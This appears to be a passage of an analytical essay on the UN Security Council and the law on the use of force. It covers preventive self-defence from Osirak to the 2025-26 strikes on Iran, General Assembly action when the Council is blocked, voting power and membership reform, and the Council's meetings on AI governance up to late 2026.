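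NATO's supporters say that Gaddafi's forces kept shelling towns and that civilians would not have been safe while he ruled. The resolution's wording is broad enough to justify much of the bombing on these grounds, but it is hard to apply to the last weeks, when the rebels were besieging Gaddafi's home town of Sirte and NATO was bombing the forces defending it. In 2016 a committee of the British Parliament concluded that an intervention to protect civilians had drifted into regime change.

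The members that objected could do little, because the authorisation had no end date and a permanent member's veto would have blocked any resolution to end it early. The Council ended it on 31 October 2011, after Gaddafi's death. South Africa, which had voted in favour, joined Russia in complaining that NATO had abused the resolution. If the authorisation had expired after, say, ninety days, NATO would have had to explain its aims and win nine votes again to renew it.

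### Osirak and the limits of self-defence

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said it had acted in self-defence because Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear bombs. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined the treaty and did not accept inspections at its own main nuclear site.

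Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 487, in which it "strongly condemns" the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and says Iraq is entitled to redress. The United States voted for the resolution after making sure it contained no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said Israel was at fault only because it had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open the possibility that a later strike would be lawful. Britain went further and said Israel had faced no armed attack and no urgent need to defend itself.

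Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers, and many developing countries, take this literally. A larger group of Western lawyers also accept anticipatory self-defence, striking first when an attack is imminent. They usually cite an 1841 letter by the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces had burned on the American side of the Niagara River. Webster wrote that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

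Preventive self-defence means attacking to remove a danger that may arise later, such as a weapon the other country hasn't built. Most lawyers say this is unlawful. In 2004 a panel of former ministers and officials appointed by Annan accepted force against an imminent attack, but said a state that fears a more distant one must take its evidence to the Council. It argued that allowing one state to act alone against a distant threat would mean allowing every state to do so.

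Supporters of a looser test reply that nuclear weapons leave no time to wait, and that a state should be able to act when it has its last chance to stop a hostile government from getting them. The argument has some force if that government has decided to use the bomb and is about to finish it. But outsiders cannot easily tell when the last chance is about to pass, and the test would also have allowed Iraq to bomb Israel's reactor.

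### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants nine days later. The United States told the Council that it was acting in collective self-defence with Israel. Israel's best argument is that the two countries were already at war because Iran had fired missiles at it in April and October 2024, but those exchanges had ended eight months earlier. Iran had far more enriched uranium than it needed for power stations, but the American director of national intelligence had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. On that evidence the strikes were preventive, and most lawyers would call them unlawful.

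The Council met several times and adopted nothing. China, Pakistan and Russia circulated a draft calling for a ceasefire, but it never came to a vote.

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while talks with it were under way. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, Israel defend strikes at UN as Iran alleges 'war crime'* (2026) reports that at an emergency meeting that day, the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, said the world had long agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, and pointed to UN resolutions that Iran had ignored. His argument resembles the case for invading Iraq, but that case relied on reviving Resolution 678, which had authorized force. The Council never passed such a resolution against Iran, and it imposed its sanctions under Article 41, which excludes armed force. Waltz also accused Iran of trying to assassinate President Trump (Iran Watch's *Iran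 Strikes Could Trigger Wider Conflict in Middle East, Secretary-General Warns* (2026) describes the meeting). An assassination plot might justify a response at the time, but hardly a war on this scale afterwards.

Russia called the US-Israeli attack on Iran armed aggression. PassBlue's *UN Security Council Falls Short of Fully Condemning US-Israeli Attack on Iran* (2026) reported that most Council members did not explicitly condemn it. Britain said only that it had "played no role".

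Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and at the Gulf states that host them, and claimed self-defence. On 11 March the Council condemned these attacks in resolution 2817 and affirmed the attacked countries' right to defend themselves. Thirteen members voted in favour. China and Russia abstained because the text did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). The Council also rejected a Russian draft that called for an end to the war without naming any party, according to Torre News' *U.N. Security Council Condemns Iran’s Retaliatory Strikes in the Middle East* (2026).

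The Council had good grounds to condemn Iran. If the American attack was unlawful, Iran could defend itself against American forces, perhaps including those at bases used for the attack, but that right would not extend to striking homes and civilian industry. The United Nations' *Implement Peace Deal Now, Speakers Urge* (2026) reports that Bahrain had counted 808 attacks between the start of the war and early July, including one on an ammonia tank in a residential district, and that Kuwait denied that anyone had launched strikes from its territory. Resolution 2817 is flawed because it deals with Iran's attacks but leaves out the American attack that came before them.

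The law on preventive strikes did not change between 1981 and 2026. Iran's record was worse than Iraq's, since the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its duties. This may explain why fewer governments sympathised with Iran, but Article 51 does not permit attacking a country for breaking inspection rules. The more important difference is that the United States was judging an ally in 1981, while in 2025 and 2026 it had done the bombing itself and could veto any condemnation.

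### Has the rule weakened?

In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. It held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception to it. By this test the ban on force still stands. Britain argued in 2003 that the Council had authorised the Iraq war, and the United States claimed self-defence in 2025, but neither said that the Charter had ceased to apply.

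The need for a justification can also make it harder for a state to use force. In March 2003 the head of the British armed forces, Michael Boyce, wanted an unambiguous statement that the invasion was lawful before he sent his troops, which is one reason Goldsmith had to drop his doubts. The legal weakness of the case also helped keep France and Germany out of the war.

But a government can nearly always find some exception to claim, and each weak claim gives the next government an example to copy. *Kosovo and the Limits of International Law* already described the bombing of Yugoslavia as part of a wider loosening of constraints on force. In 1999 Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, warned the Council that "the virus of a unilateral approach could spread". He was foreign minister in February 2022, when President Putin cited Kosovo, Iraq, Libya and Article 51 in the speech that announced the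 invasion of Ukraine. Putin would probably have invaded without those examples, but they made it easier for him to accuse his critics of hypocrisy.

How other governments react matters as much as what the attacker says, because a customary rule depends partly on states objecting to breaches. Most states rejected humanitarian intervention after 1999, and few accepted the revival argument in 2003, so neither became law. The status of preventive self-defence is less certain. All fifteen Council members condemned it in 1981, but most avoided the subject in 2026. Many may have kept quiet out of fear of the United States rather than agreement with it, but a government planning its own preventive strike will still notice the silence.

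## Can the General Assembly act when the Council is blocked?

When a veto stops the Council, governments can take the matter to the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly can condemn an invasion, recommend sanctions and send peacekeepers to a country that agrees to host them. But it can't order a state to stop fighting or to impose sanctions, so its resolutions have worked best when the governments concerned were already willing to cooperate.

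### Uniting for Peace

In January 1950 the Soviet Union began boycotting the Council because the Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war, still held China's seat. Its delegate was therefore absent in June, when North Korea invaded South Korea and the Council recommended that states help the South. He returned on 1 August and blocked further action. Dean Acheson, then US Secretary of State, proposed moving the work to the Assembly, where the United States could count on most of the 60 members. On 3 November the Assembly adopted resolution 377 by 52 votes to 5, with 2 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against.

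Under the UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), the Assembly takes up an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression when the Council fails to act because its permanent members disagree. The Assembly may then recommend "collective measures", which can include armed force only after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

If the Assembly is not already meeting, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours. Any nine of the Council's fifteen members can call one, as can a majority of UN members, now 97. In 1950, when the Council was smaller, the threshold was seven Council members. A permanent member can't veto the Council's call because it is a procedural decision. In February 2022, two days after Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted to call a session, which went ahead despite Russia's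 vote against it.

The Assembly also asked every government to keep some troops ready for UN service. Few offered any, so this plan failed much as Article 43 had.

Erica Gaston (2026) points out in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*, a review for United Nations University, that the 1950 resolution gave the Assembly no new powers. The Charter already let it discuss and make recommendations on almost anything. Under Article 11, however, it must refer any question that requires "action" to the Council. In the Certain Expenses opinion, the International Court of Justice took "action" to mean coercive measures.

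The General Assembly needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a recommendation on peace and security, counting only votes for and against. The Assembly's recommendations don't bind governments, but it can make binding decisions about the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, and can set up new bodies to carry out its work.

### Korea and Suez

Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Council draft resolution calling on China to withdraw them. In February 1951 the Assembly found that China had engaged in aggression. On 18 May it recommended that every state stop sending arms, oil and other strategic goods to China and North Korea. Forty-seven members voted in favour, eight abstained, and the Soviet Union and its allies refused to take part. The United States had already banned its own trade with China, so the recommendation mainly helped it persuade other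 states to restrict theirs. The Soviet Union kept supplying China's army, though a binding order would hardly have stopped it either.

The Assembly achieved more in 1956. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October under a secret plan with Britain and France, which then vetoed draft Council resolutions calling for Israel to withdraw. Seven Council members, the minimum required, voted to call the first emergency special session. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and, at Canada's suggestion, created the first armed UN peacekeeping force. About 6,000 peacekeepers replaced the invading troops, and the British and French had left by Christmas.

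American and Soviet pressure did more than the Assembly to end the fighting, but the force gave Britain and France a less humiliating way to leave. The force also needed Egypt's consent, which Egypt withdrew in May 1967. The peacekeepers left, and war broke out in June.

During the Suez crisis, the Assembly also called on the Soviet Union to withdraw its army from Hungary, where it was crushing an uprising. The Soviet Union refused, and no government was prepared to force it to comply.

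### The votes on Ukraine

On 2 March 2022, the Assembly voted 141 to 5, with 35 abstentions, to deplore Russia's aggression against Ukraine and demand that Russia withdraw. In October, 143 members voted to reject Russia's claim to have annexed four Ukrainian regions.

Support was lower when a resolution had practical consequences. In April 2022 the Assembly suspended Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. The suspension took effect at once because the Assembly elects that body's members. In November, 94 members voted to recommend a register of the damage Russia had caused, as a step towards compensation, with 14 against and 73 abstaining. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, set up the register in The Hague the following year.

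The largest change came in February 2025, when a Ukrainian and European text reaffirming Ukraine's territorial integrity won only 93 votes, with 18 against and 65 abstentions. The United States, which under President Trump was seeking a deal with Russia, joined Russia in voting against it. The United States also proposed a shorter text that did not blame Russia, but abstained on it after European governments amended it in the Assembly. Later that day the Council adopted the American text unchanged, because Russia could veto the amendments there.

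Most of the governments that changed their vote as the total fell from 141 to 93 abstained or stayed away, so the fall does not mean that 48 governments had come to support the invasion. Some probably wanted to leave room for the American talks. The Assembly has continued to adopt resolutions on the war, demanding in December 2025 that Russia return Ukrainian children and calling in February 2026 for an immediate ceasefire. But none of the ten resolutions from its emergency special session on Ukraine recommends sanctions on Russia, and Western governments imposed theirs without waiting for the Assembly.

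### A debate after every veto

In April 2022 the Assembly adopted resolution 76/262 without a vote. Liechtenstein had proposed it, and Britain, France and the United States were among its 83 co-sponsors. Whenever a permanent member casts a veto, the Assembly must debate the situation within ten working days, unless an emergency special session is already dealing with it. *GA Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate* traces the final push for the rule to Russia's vetoes on climate change and Ukraine.

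The debate can't overturn the veto, and the Assembly need not vote on anything afterwards. Its president sends the Council a summary, which since 2025 has been supposed to include recommendations. Gaston lists 20 occasions between May 2022 and April 2026 when permanent members cast vetoes. Fourteen led to debates under the new rule. The other six, on Ukraine and Gaza, went to emergency special sessions, and the Assembly adopted a resolution each time. Governments seem to agree on a text more easily when they meet for that purpose.

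In April 2026, China and Russia vetoed a draft demanding that Iran stop attacking merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In the debate, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, urged members to propose their own resolutions, but none did. Gaston calls this a missed opportunity because the Assembly has often called for ceasefires and asked the Secretary-General to mediate.

The debate on 1 October 2026 about the vetoed panel of experts for Iran was similar. China's delegate, Sun Lei, said his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong", and blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran. The European Union's delegate replied that the panel was needed more than ever. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's new president, conceded that the procedure "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action", as Global Issues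 reported. The Assembly could have set up its own investigative body, as it did in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria, but Iran and Russia would not have had to cooperate with it.

It is hard to find a veto that the rule has prevented. In November 2024 Philemon Yang, then the Assembly's president, said that vetoes had become more frequent since 2022 (United Nations' *Russian Federation's Recent Vetoing of Security Council Resolution on Sudanese Conflict*). The wars in Ukraine and Gaza could explain the increase, so it doesn't prove that the debates have no effect. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, dismissed the rule as self-promotion by the country that wrote it (Global Issues' *General Assembly debates Security Council's rising veto use* (2024)). But he said this at an Assembly meeting on the veto, and Russia, like the other permanent members, still attends these meetings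 to defend its votes.

### How the Western Sahara mission ended

Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975. The Polisario Front, which Algeria supports, fought for independence until a ceasefire in 1991. The Council then sent a peacekeeping mission, MINURSO, to monitor the truce and organise a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who could vote. In 2020 Polisario said it was taking up arms again, but the mission kept monitoring the ceasefire line and investigating incidents.

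The Council usually renewed the mission a year at a time. When it did so in October 2025, it also endorsed Morocco's plan for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty as a basis for talks. A year later the United States proposed making that plan the only basis and removing the word "referendum" from the mission's name. On 30 October 2026 eleven Council members voted for the American draft and three abstained, but Russia vetoed it.

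Russia then proposed extending the mission for a year without changes. Three members voted in favour, eleven abstained and the United States voted against (ABC Color, *El Consejo de Seguridad no logra renovar misión de ONU*, 2026). *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions* (The Standard, 2026) wrongly counts the American vote as a second veto. The draft would have failed without the American vote, because it was six votes short of the nine it needed (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026).

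The mandate expired the next day. Russia's veto was the immediate reason, but most of the Council also declined to keep the mission on its old terms. Morocco, which controls most of the territory, welcomed the outcome and said the mission's staff should leave.

The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November, after the UN had begun closing the mission. Russia's delegate said the American draft had marginalised Polisario (Europa Press' *Rusia defiende su veto a la resolución de EEUU sobre el Sáhara* (2026)). The European Union complained that the mission had to leave in a hurry, without a proper transition (Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026)). On 1 December the last 30 observers left their posts east of the wall dividing the territory, and the UN aims to complete the withdrawal by 31 January 2027, according to RTVE's *La ONU retira a sus últimos observadores del este del Sáhara Occidental*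 (2026).

A week after the debate, Gaston (2026) argued in *Beyond the Veto* that the Assembly could use its own authority to continue the mission's work. She had described several precedents the year before in United Nations University's *Could the General Assembly authorize peacekeepers to address ongoing crises?* The Assembly can create a mission itself, as it did over Suez. It can also change or extend one that the Council set up, as it did in Lebanon in 1958 and later in the Congo, where the Council went along with the changes. Or it can give the work to a new body, as it did in Afghanistan in the 1990s, when a special office took over from a Council mission that had lapsed.

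The Assembly would have had to act before midnight on 31 October to extend MINURSO without a break. An office like the one in Afghanistan is still possible, and could at least keep some UN staff in contact with both sides. But the Assembly can't send people into a territory without the consent of whoever governs it, and Morocco wants the UN to leave. Supporters would also need a two-thirds majority, which looks difficult after eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for Morocco's plan.

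### Could the Assembly recommend sanctions or war?

The Assembly can recommend sanctions, as it did against China in 1951. In September 2024 it asked states to stop importing goods from Israeli settlements and to withhold arms that Israel might use in the occupied Palestinian territories. A government can usually stop trading with another country without anyone's permission, so the Assembly does not need Chapter VII to make such a request. But a recommendation gives a government less legal protection than a Council order, because Article 103 gives priority over other treaties only to obligations under the Charter, and a recommendation creates none. A state that broke a trade agreement to follow a recommendation would have to find its defence in the agreement itself.

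Whether the Assembly can authorise force is more contentious. Supporters of an Assembly role point out that the Charter gives the Council "primary" responsibility for peace, which implies that another body has some too. The former UN lawyer Larry Johnson agrees that the Assembly can act when a veto blocks the Council (Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*), but that doesn't settle whether it can authorise force. The Soviet Union argued in 1950 that it could not. The great powers had joined the UN on condition that they could veto enforcement, and if two-thirds of the Assembly could approve what a veto had blocked, the Charter would in effect have changed without the consent of all five permanent members.

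Whether the Assembly may recommend force matters little when one state has attacked another. Article 51 already lets other countries fight for the victim, so a recommendation could encourage them but isn't legally necessary. It matters much more in cases like Rwanda or Kosovo, where a government is killing its own people. The Assembly would then have to legalize a war that Article 2(4) forbids, which would add a third exception to the ban on force. The International Court of Justice has said that only the Council can order coercive action, but it has not decided whether the Assembly may recommend it.

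The Soviet objection has the stronger basis in the Charter's text, since the drafters gave the Council the power to authorise force under Chapter VII. Still, a rescue recommended by two-thirds of the world's governments would be much easier to defend as legitimate than one that a single alliance undertook on its own authority.

As dozens of former colonies joined the UN, the United States also found that it could not always count on the majority it had in 1950. Four of the six emergency special sessions that opened between 1967 and 1997 were about Israel. In 1999 some NATO officials considered taking the Kosovo crisis to the Assembly, but they were not sure of winning two-thirds of the votes and did not try.

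## Would a different membership make the Council legitimate?

The General Assembly can't take over the Council's enforcement powers, so many governments have tried to change the Council's membership instead. In 1945 the UN had 51 members and the Council had eleven seats, or one for about every five countries. The Council grew to fifteen seats in 1965, when the UN had 117 members. It still has fifteen seats, but the UN now has 193 members, or about thirteen for every seat.

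The Assembly shares out the ten elected seats by region:

| Region | UN members | Permanent seats | Elected seats | UN members per seat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 54 | 0 | 3 | 18 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The last group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, has about a seventh of the world's people and a third of the seats (Chesterman, *Untied Nations?*, 2025). Africa has no permanent seat, although about half of the Council's sanctions regimes concern African countries.

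### How much is a vote worth?

Counting seats understates the inequality, because only five seats come with a veto. In 1954 the scholars Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, members vote yes one after another in random order, and at some point one member's vote turns a losing draft into a winning one. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it casts that deciding vote.

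If a permanent member's abstention counts as a no, a draft resolution needs the votes of all five permanent members and at least four elected ones to pass. An elected member therefore casts the deciding vote only if it is the ninth to vote for the draft, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones.

- It comes ninth in one order out of fifteen.
- There are 3,003 ways to choose the eight members who vote before it. Only 84 of these include all five permanent members.
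- Its index is therefore 1/15 × 84/3,003, or 0.19 per cent.

The ten elected members together have 1.9 per cent of the voting power. The five permanent members have the other 98.1 per cent, or 19.6 per cent each, which is 105 times as much as an elected member. The 1965 enlargement slightly reduced each elected member's power, from 0.22 to 0.19 per cent, because more countries now shared the small amount that the veto left to elected members (Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good*).

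Other indices give a smaller gap. The Banzhaf index ignores the order of voting and counts the combinations of votes in which a member could change the result by switching sides. A permanent member can do this in 848 combinations and an elected member in 84, a ratio of about ten to one. All ten elected members together still have slightly less power than one permanent member, according to *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023). The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning coalitions with no votes to spare and gives a ratio of 2.5 to one. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, warns that critics and defenders of a voting rule can each choose the index that suits them.

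None of these figures allows for alliances or for permanent members that abstain. When no permanent member wants to use its veto, the elected members matter much more than 0.19 per cent suggests. In 2025, for example, the Council renewed the arms embargo on South Sudan with the minimum nine votes. But the indices also omit the advantage permanent members have because they never leave the Council. Chesterman thinks their experience and institutional memory matter more than the veto in their daily dealings with elected members.

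### Three plans for a larger Council

Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, known as the Group of Four, support one another's claims to permanent seats. In 2005 they proposed a Council of 25, with eleven permanent members and fourteen elected ones. The six new permanent members would have been the four and two African countries. These six would not have used a veto for at least fifteen years. The four never put their proposal to a vote.

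In the Ezulwini Consensus, adopted the same year, the African Union called for at least two permanent seats and two more elected seats for Africa. It opposes the veto in principle but says that as long as the veto exists, new permanent members should have it "as a matter of common justice". This position is consistent, but adding vetoes could make the Council easier to block. If each permanent member independently objected to one draft in ten, 59 per cent of drafts would pass without a veto with five permanent members, but only 48 per cent would with seven. Real objections often overlap, so the difference would probably be smaller.

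A third group, Uniting for Consensus, wants no new permanent members. It includes Canada, Italy, Pakistan and Turkey, and proposes a Council of 27 in which all the new seats are elected, according to Free Press Journal's *UNSC Reform Cannot Remain Hostage To Interests Of A Select Few Nations*. Rivalry explains some of this, since Pakistan opposes a permanent seat for India and Italy opposes one for Germany. But the group also argues that elected members must answer to the Assembly, whereas a permanent member keeps its seat however it behaves. For example, Germany unexpectedly lost an election for a two-year seat to Austria and Portugal in June 2026, and CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* suggests that some governments were punishing it for its stance on Gaza.

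India objects that adding only elected members would not fundamentally change how the Council decides, and calculations of voting power support this. If a Council of 27 needed 16 votes, about the same proportion as now, each permanent member would still have 19.3 per cent of the voting power, and each elected member would have 0.17 per cent, less than today. But a new permanent member without a veto would have no more voting power than an elected one. Such a seat would give India worthwhile experience, status and freedom from elections, but it would not weaken the existing vetoes.

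### Why the talks go nowhere

Under Article 108, two-thirds of the UN's members (currently 129 of 193) must vote for an amendment to the Charter. Two-thirds must then ratify it, including all five permanent members. Any of the five can therefore block an amendment by not ratifying it.

Reform may still be possible. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to add four elected seats, France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. But all five permanent members had ratified the change by August 1965, partly because they wanted good relations with the newly independent states. The amendment did not change the permanent seats or the veto, however.

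The General Assembly set up a working group on the Council's membership in December 1993 and authorised negotiations between governments in 2008. Governments have never agreed to work from a single draft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) considers one reason for the deadlock. In the Pact for the Future, a declaration adopted in September 2024, world leaders promised to enlarge the Council and to treat Africa's lack of representation as a historical injustice to be corrected first. They also agreed to work towards a single model for reform, but did not set a deadline or say how many seats the Council should have or who should have a veto.

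On 28 July 2026 the Assembly postponed the negotiations to its next session, as it does every year. India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, complained that seventeen rounds had produced nothing and demanded a negotiating text with a timetable (Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*). China welcomed the postponement, called the talks "the only legitimate platform" for reform and insisted on consensus (Xinhua's *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*, 2026). Requiring consensus lets a few objectors prevent a vote, which suits a country that already has a permanent seat.

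The United States has endorsed permanent seats for Germany, India and Japan, and in 2024 it endorsed two for African countries, without veto power. But Chesterman notes that it has never supported a formal proposal or said what the whole Council should look like. In September 2026 Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's outgoing president, said that several options for reform were under discussion for the first time, but that agreement from the five permanent members was "not really realistic" (Louis, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*, 2026). Her successor, Khalilur Rahman, intends to lead the process himself (IANS, *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process*, 2026).

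### Does legitimacy depend on who is a member?

Reformers usually argue that governments will respect the Council's decisions more if its membership looks fair. The American political scientist Ian Hurd doubted this in a 2008 article, *Myths of Membership*. He found logical or factual problems in each of several versions of the argument. A permanent seat for India, for example, would hardly make Pakistan feel better represented. Even a Council of 27 would leave out 166 countries. Governments may also appeal to legitimacy because it sounds better than asking for status.

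Governments' statements about the Council give reformers some support. Binder and Heupel (2015), in *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, found that states in General Assembly debates criticized the Council much more than they praised it, and complained more about procedure than about results. In related work on more than 1,500 statements from 1991 to 2009, Binder and Heupel found that membership was one of three factors that helped explain what states said. But governments risk little by criticizing the Council in a speech, so these statements are weak evidence that they would obey more sanctions if the Council had different members, especially as governments that complain about the Council still compete for seats on it.

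Erik Voeten, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that governments value the Council's approval of force because the Council is a pact among powerful states, not because it is fair or representative. When the United States wants to go to war, other countries can't be sure how far it will go. If China and Russia let a resolution pass, that suggests the war's aims are limited and that neither country will resist it. This explanation fits the 1991 war over Kuwait better than one based on fairness, since the Council was no more representative then than it is now. On Voeten's view, a new member would add to the Council's authority only if other governments cared whether that country might resist.

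These arguments are about whether states believe the Council has the right to make decisions for them. In 2006 the American scholars Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane asked when an international institution really has that right. They proposed that it must not persistently violate basic human rights, must do more good than states could achieve without it, and must broadly live up to its own aims and procedures. It should also provide reliable information, work openly enough for others to hold it to account, and be able to revise its goals. They did not require it to be fully just, because states disagree about what justice means.

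Buchanan and Keohane later judged that the Council passes this test despite serious flaws. Its members negotiate in secret, no court has a general power to review its decisions, and permanent members face few consequences for irresponsible vetoes. By these standards, a wider membership would help only if it made the Council more useful or more accountable, and none of the three plans does much to ensure either.

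*The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) proposed a way to make governments accountable for starting preventive wars. A government would first have to present its evidence to the Council and agree to let an independent commission investigate after the war. If the commission found the war unjustified, the attackers would compensate the victims. If it found the war justified, the countries that had opposed it would help pay for reconstruction. If a veto still blocked the Council, a coalition of democracies might authorise the war instead.

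Under such a scheme, the United States and Britain would have had to pay for their mistake about Iraq's weapons, which might have made them more cautious. But it is hard to see who would have collected the money. China and Russia would also probably regard a coalition of democracies as a Western alliance. Buchanan and Keohane themselves later became sceptical about the coalition.

### What an elected seat can bring

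Elected members may also come under pressure to vote with a richer country. In a 2006 study, the economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that a country's aid from the United States rose by 59 per cent when it joined the Council, and its aid from the UN by 8 per cent. The effect was larger in years when the Council faced important decisions. Aid fell again when the country left, so a general improvement in its relations with the United States is unlikely to explain the rise.

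The timing of the money strongly suggests that the United States was trying to influence votes, though Kuziemko and Werker did not show that it changed particular ones. The United States has also punished countries for voting against its wishes. After Yemen voted against authorising force over Kuwait in 1990, it cut off about $70 million in yearly aid. Adding more poor countries would make the Council look more representative, but some of them might depend too heavily on aid to vote independently.

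### The case for the veto

The League of Nations failed to keep the great powers as members. The United States never joined, Germany and Japan announced in 1933 that they were leaving, Italy did the same in 1937, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. In 1945 neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would join an organisation that could order sanctions or war against it. Chesterman calls the veto the "Faustian bargain" that made the UN possible, and no permanent member has ever left.

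The veto also stops the Council from starting a war between the great powers. It came closest in 1950, when a Soviet boycott allowed it to recommend force against North Korea, a Soviet ally. Within months, American troops were fighting Chinese troops, and Soviet pilots were secretly fighting American aircraft. If a majority could have outvoted the Soviet Union or the United States, the Council would have taken such risks more often.

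Cai Congyan, a Chinese international lawyer whose work Chesterman reviews, adds that small states have good reason to fear what the great powers might do, so inaction can be the lesser evil. The invasion of Iraq shows why they might think so. But the argument doesn't fit several of the vetoes on Syria, which blocked food convoys and chemical weapons investigators rather than an invasion. Preventing a great-power war requires letting permanent members block force or sanctions against themselves, and perhaps against close allies. A veto limited to those cases would keep most of the benefit, but all five permanent members would have to ratify the Charter amendment imposing that limit.

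Even this defence partly supports changing the membership. If the Council's authority comes from a pact among the powerful, the pact should include today's powers, not only the victors of 1945. According to World Politics Review's *Why Is No One Talking About UNSC Reform Anymore?*, the seven largest Western economies, three of which have permanent seats, produced 51 per cent of global output in 1989 but now produce 30 per cent. This reasoning gives India the best claim to a new permanent seat, although Africa should come first on grounds of fairness.

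## Could the Council act against dangerous AI development?

The Council has the legal authority to find that dangerous AI development threatens the peace and to order every state to control it. But it can't enforce such an order against the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI companies and can veto its resolutions. By late November 2026, it had held several meetings on AI without ordering anything.

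### Three years of meetings

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. There, Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to govern the technology. The United States called another meeting in December 2024. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta, told that meeting there was "no evidence that current forms of AI present any existential risk", according to the Council's record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). He expected AI to surpass people eventually but to stay under their control.

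Under President Trump, the United States opposed any international control of AI. In September 2025 South Korea's president chaired a meeting at which many speakers, including Britain's, wanted formal measures on military uses of AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025). That December France and three elected members, Denmark, Greece and Slovenia, promised in a joint statement to keep following AI's effects on peace, but took no position on governance. The Stimson Center thinks this careful wording reflects disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

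The meeting of 23 September 2026 dealt more directly with the development of powerful AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new scientific panel on AI, told members that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for common standards for advanced AI and a system for reporting incidents. Amodei also proposed an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, and methods for governments to verify what advanced systems can do (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speeches). Governments could agree to all of these measures by treaty, without Chapter VII.

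The five permanent members disagreed about global AI governance. Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". The Russian news site CNews reported that he wanted a global system of governance as soon as possible, with technical standards and emergency procedures. But he wanted it to work by consensus, which would let China block any rule it opposed.

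Russia's delegate said each state should set its own controls, according to Xinhua. The Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported that the Russian mission also objected to using the Council for this purpose because it expected the Western members to impose an approach that protected their lead. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, urged governments to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies and that Britain would make AI central to its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

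On 24 November the Council held another debate, on technology and conflict. Guterres said it had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising peace, and called for common ways to verify risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Global Issues reported that an informal group of Council experts on technology had first met six days earlier. But about 100 countries had just failed in Geneva to start negotiations on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons, a much narrower subject than AI development. The Council had still not made an Article 39 determination about AI or taken any Chapter VII measure against its development.

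### What could an Article 39 determination rest on?

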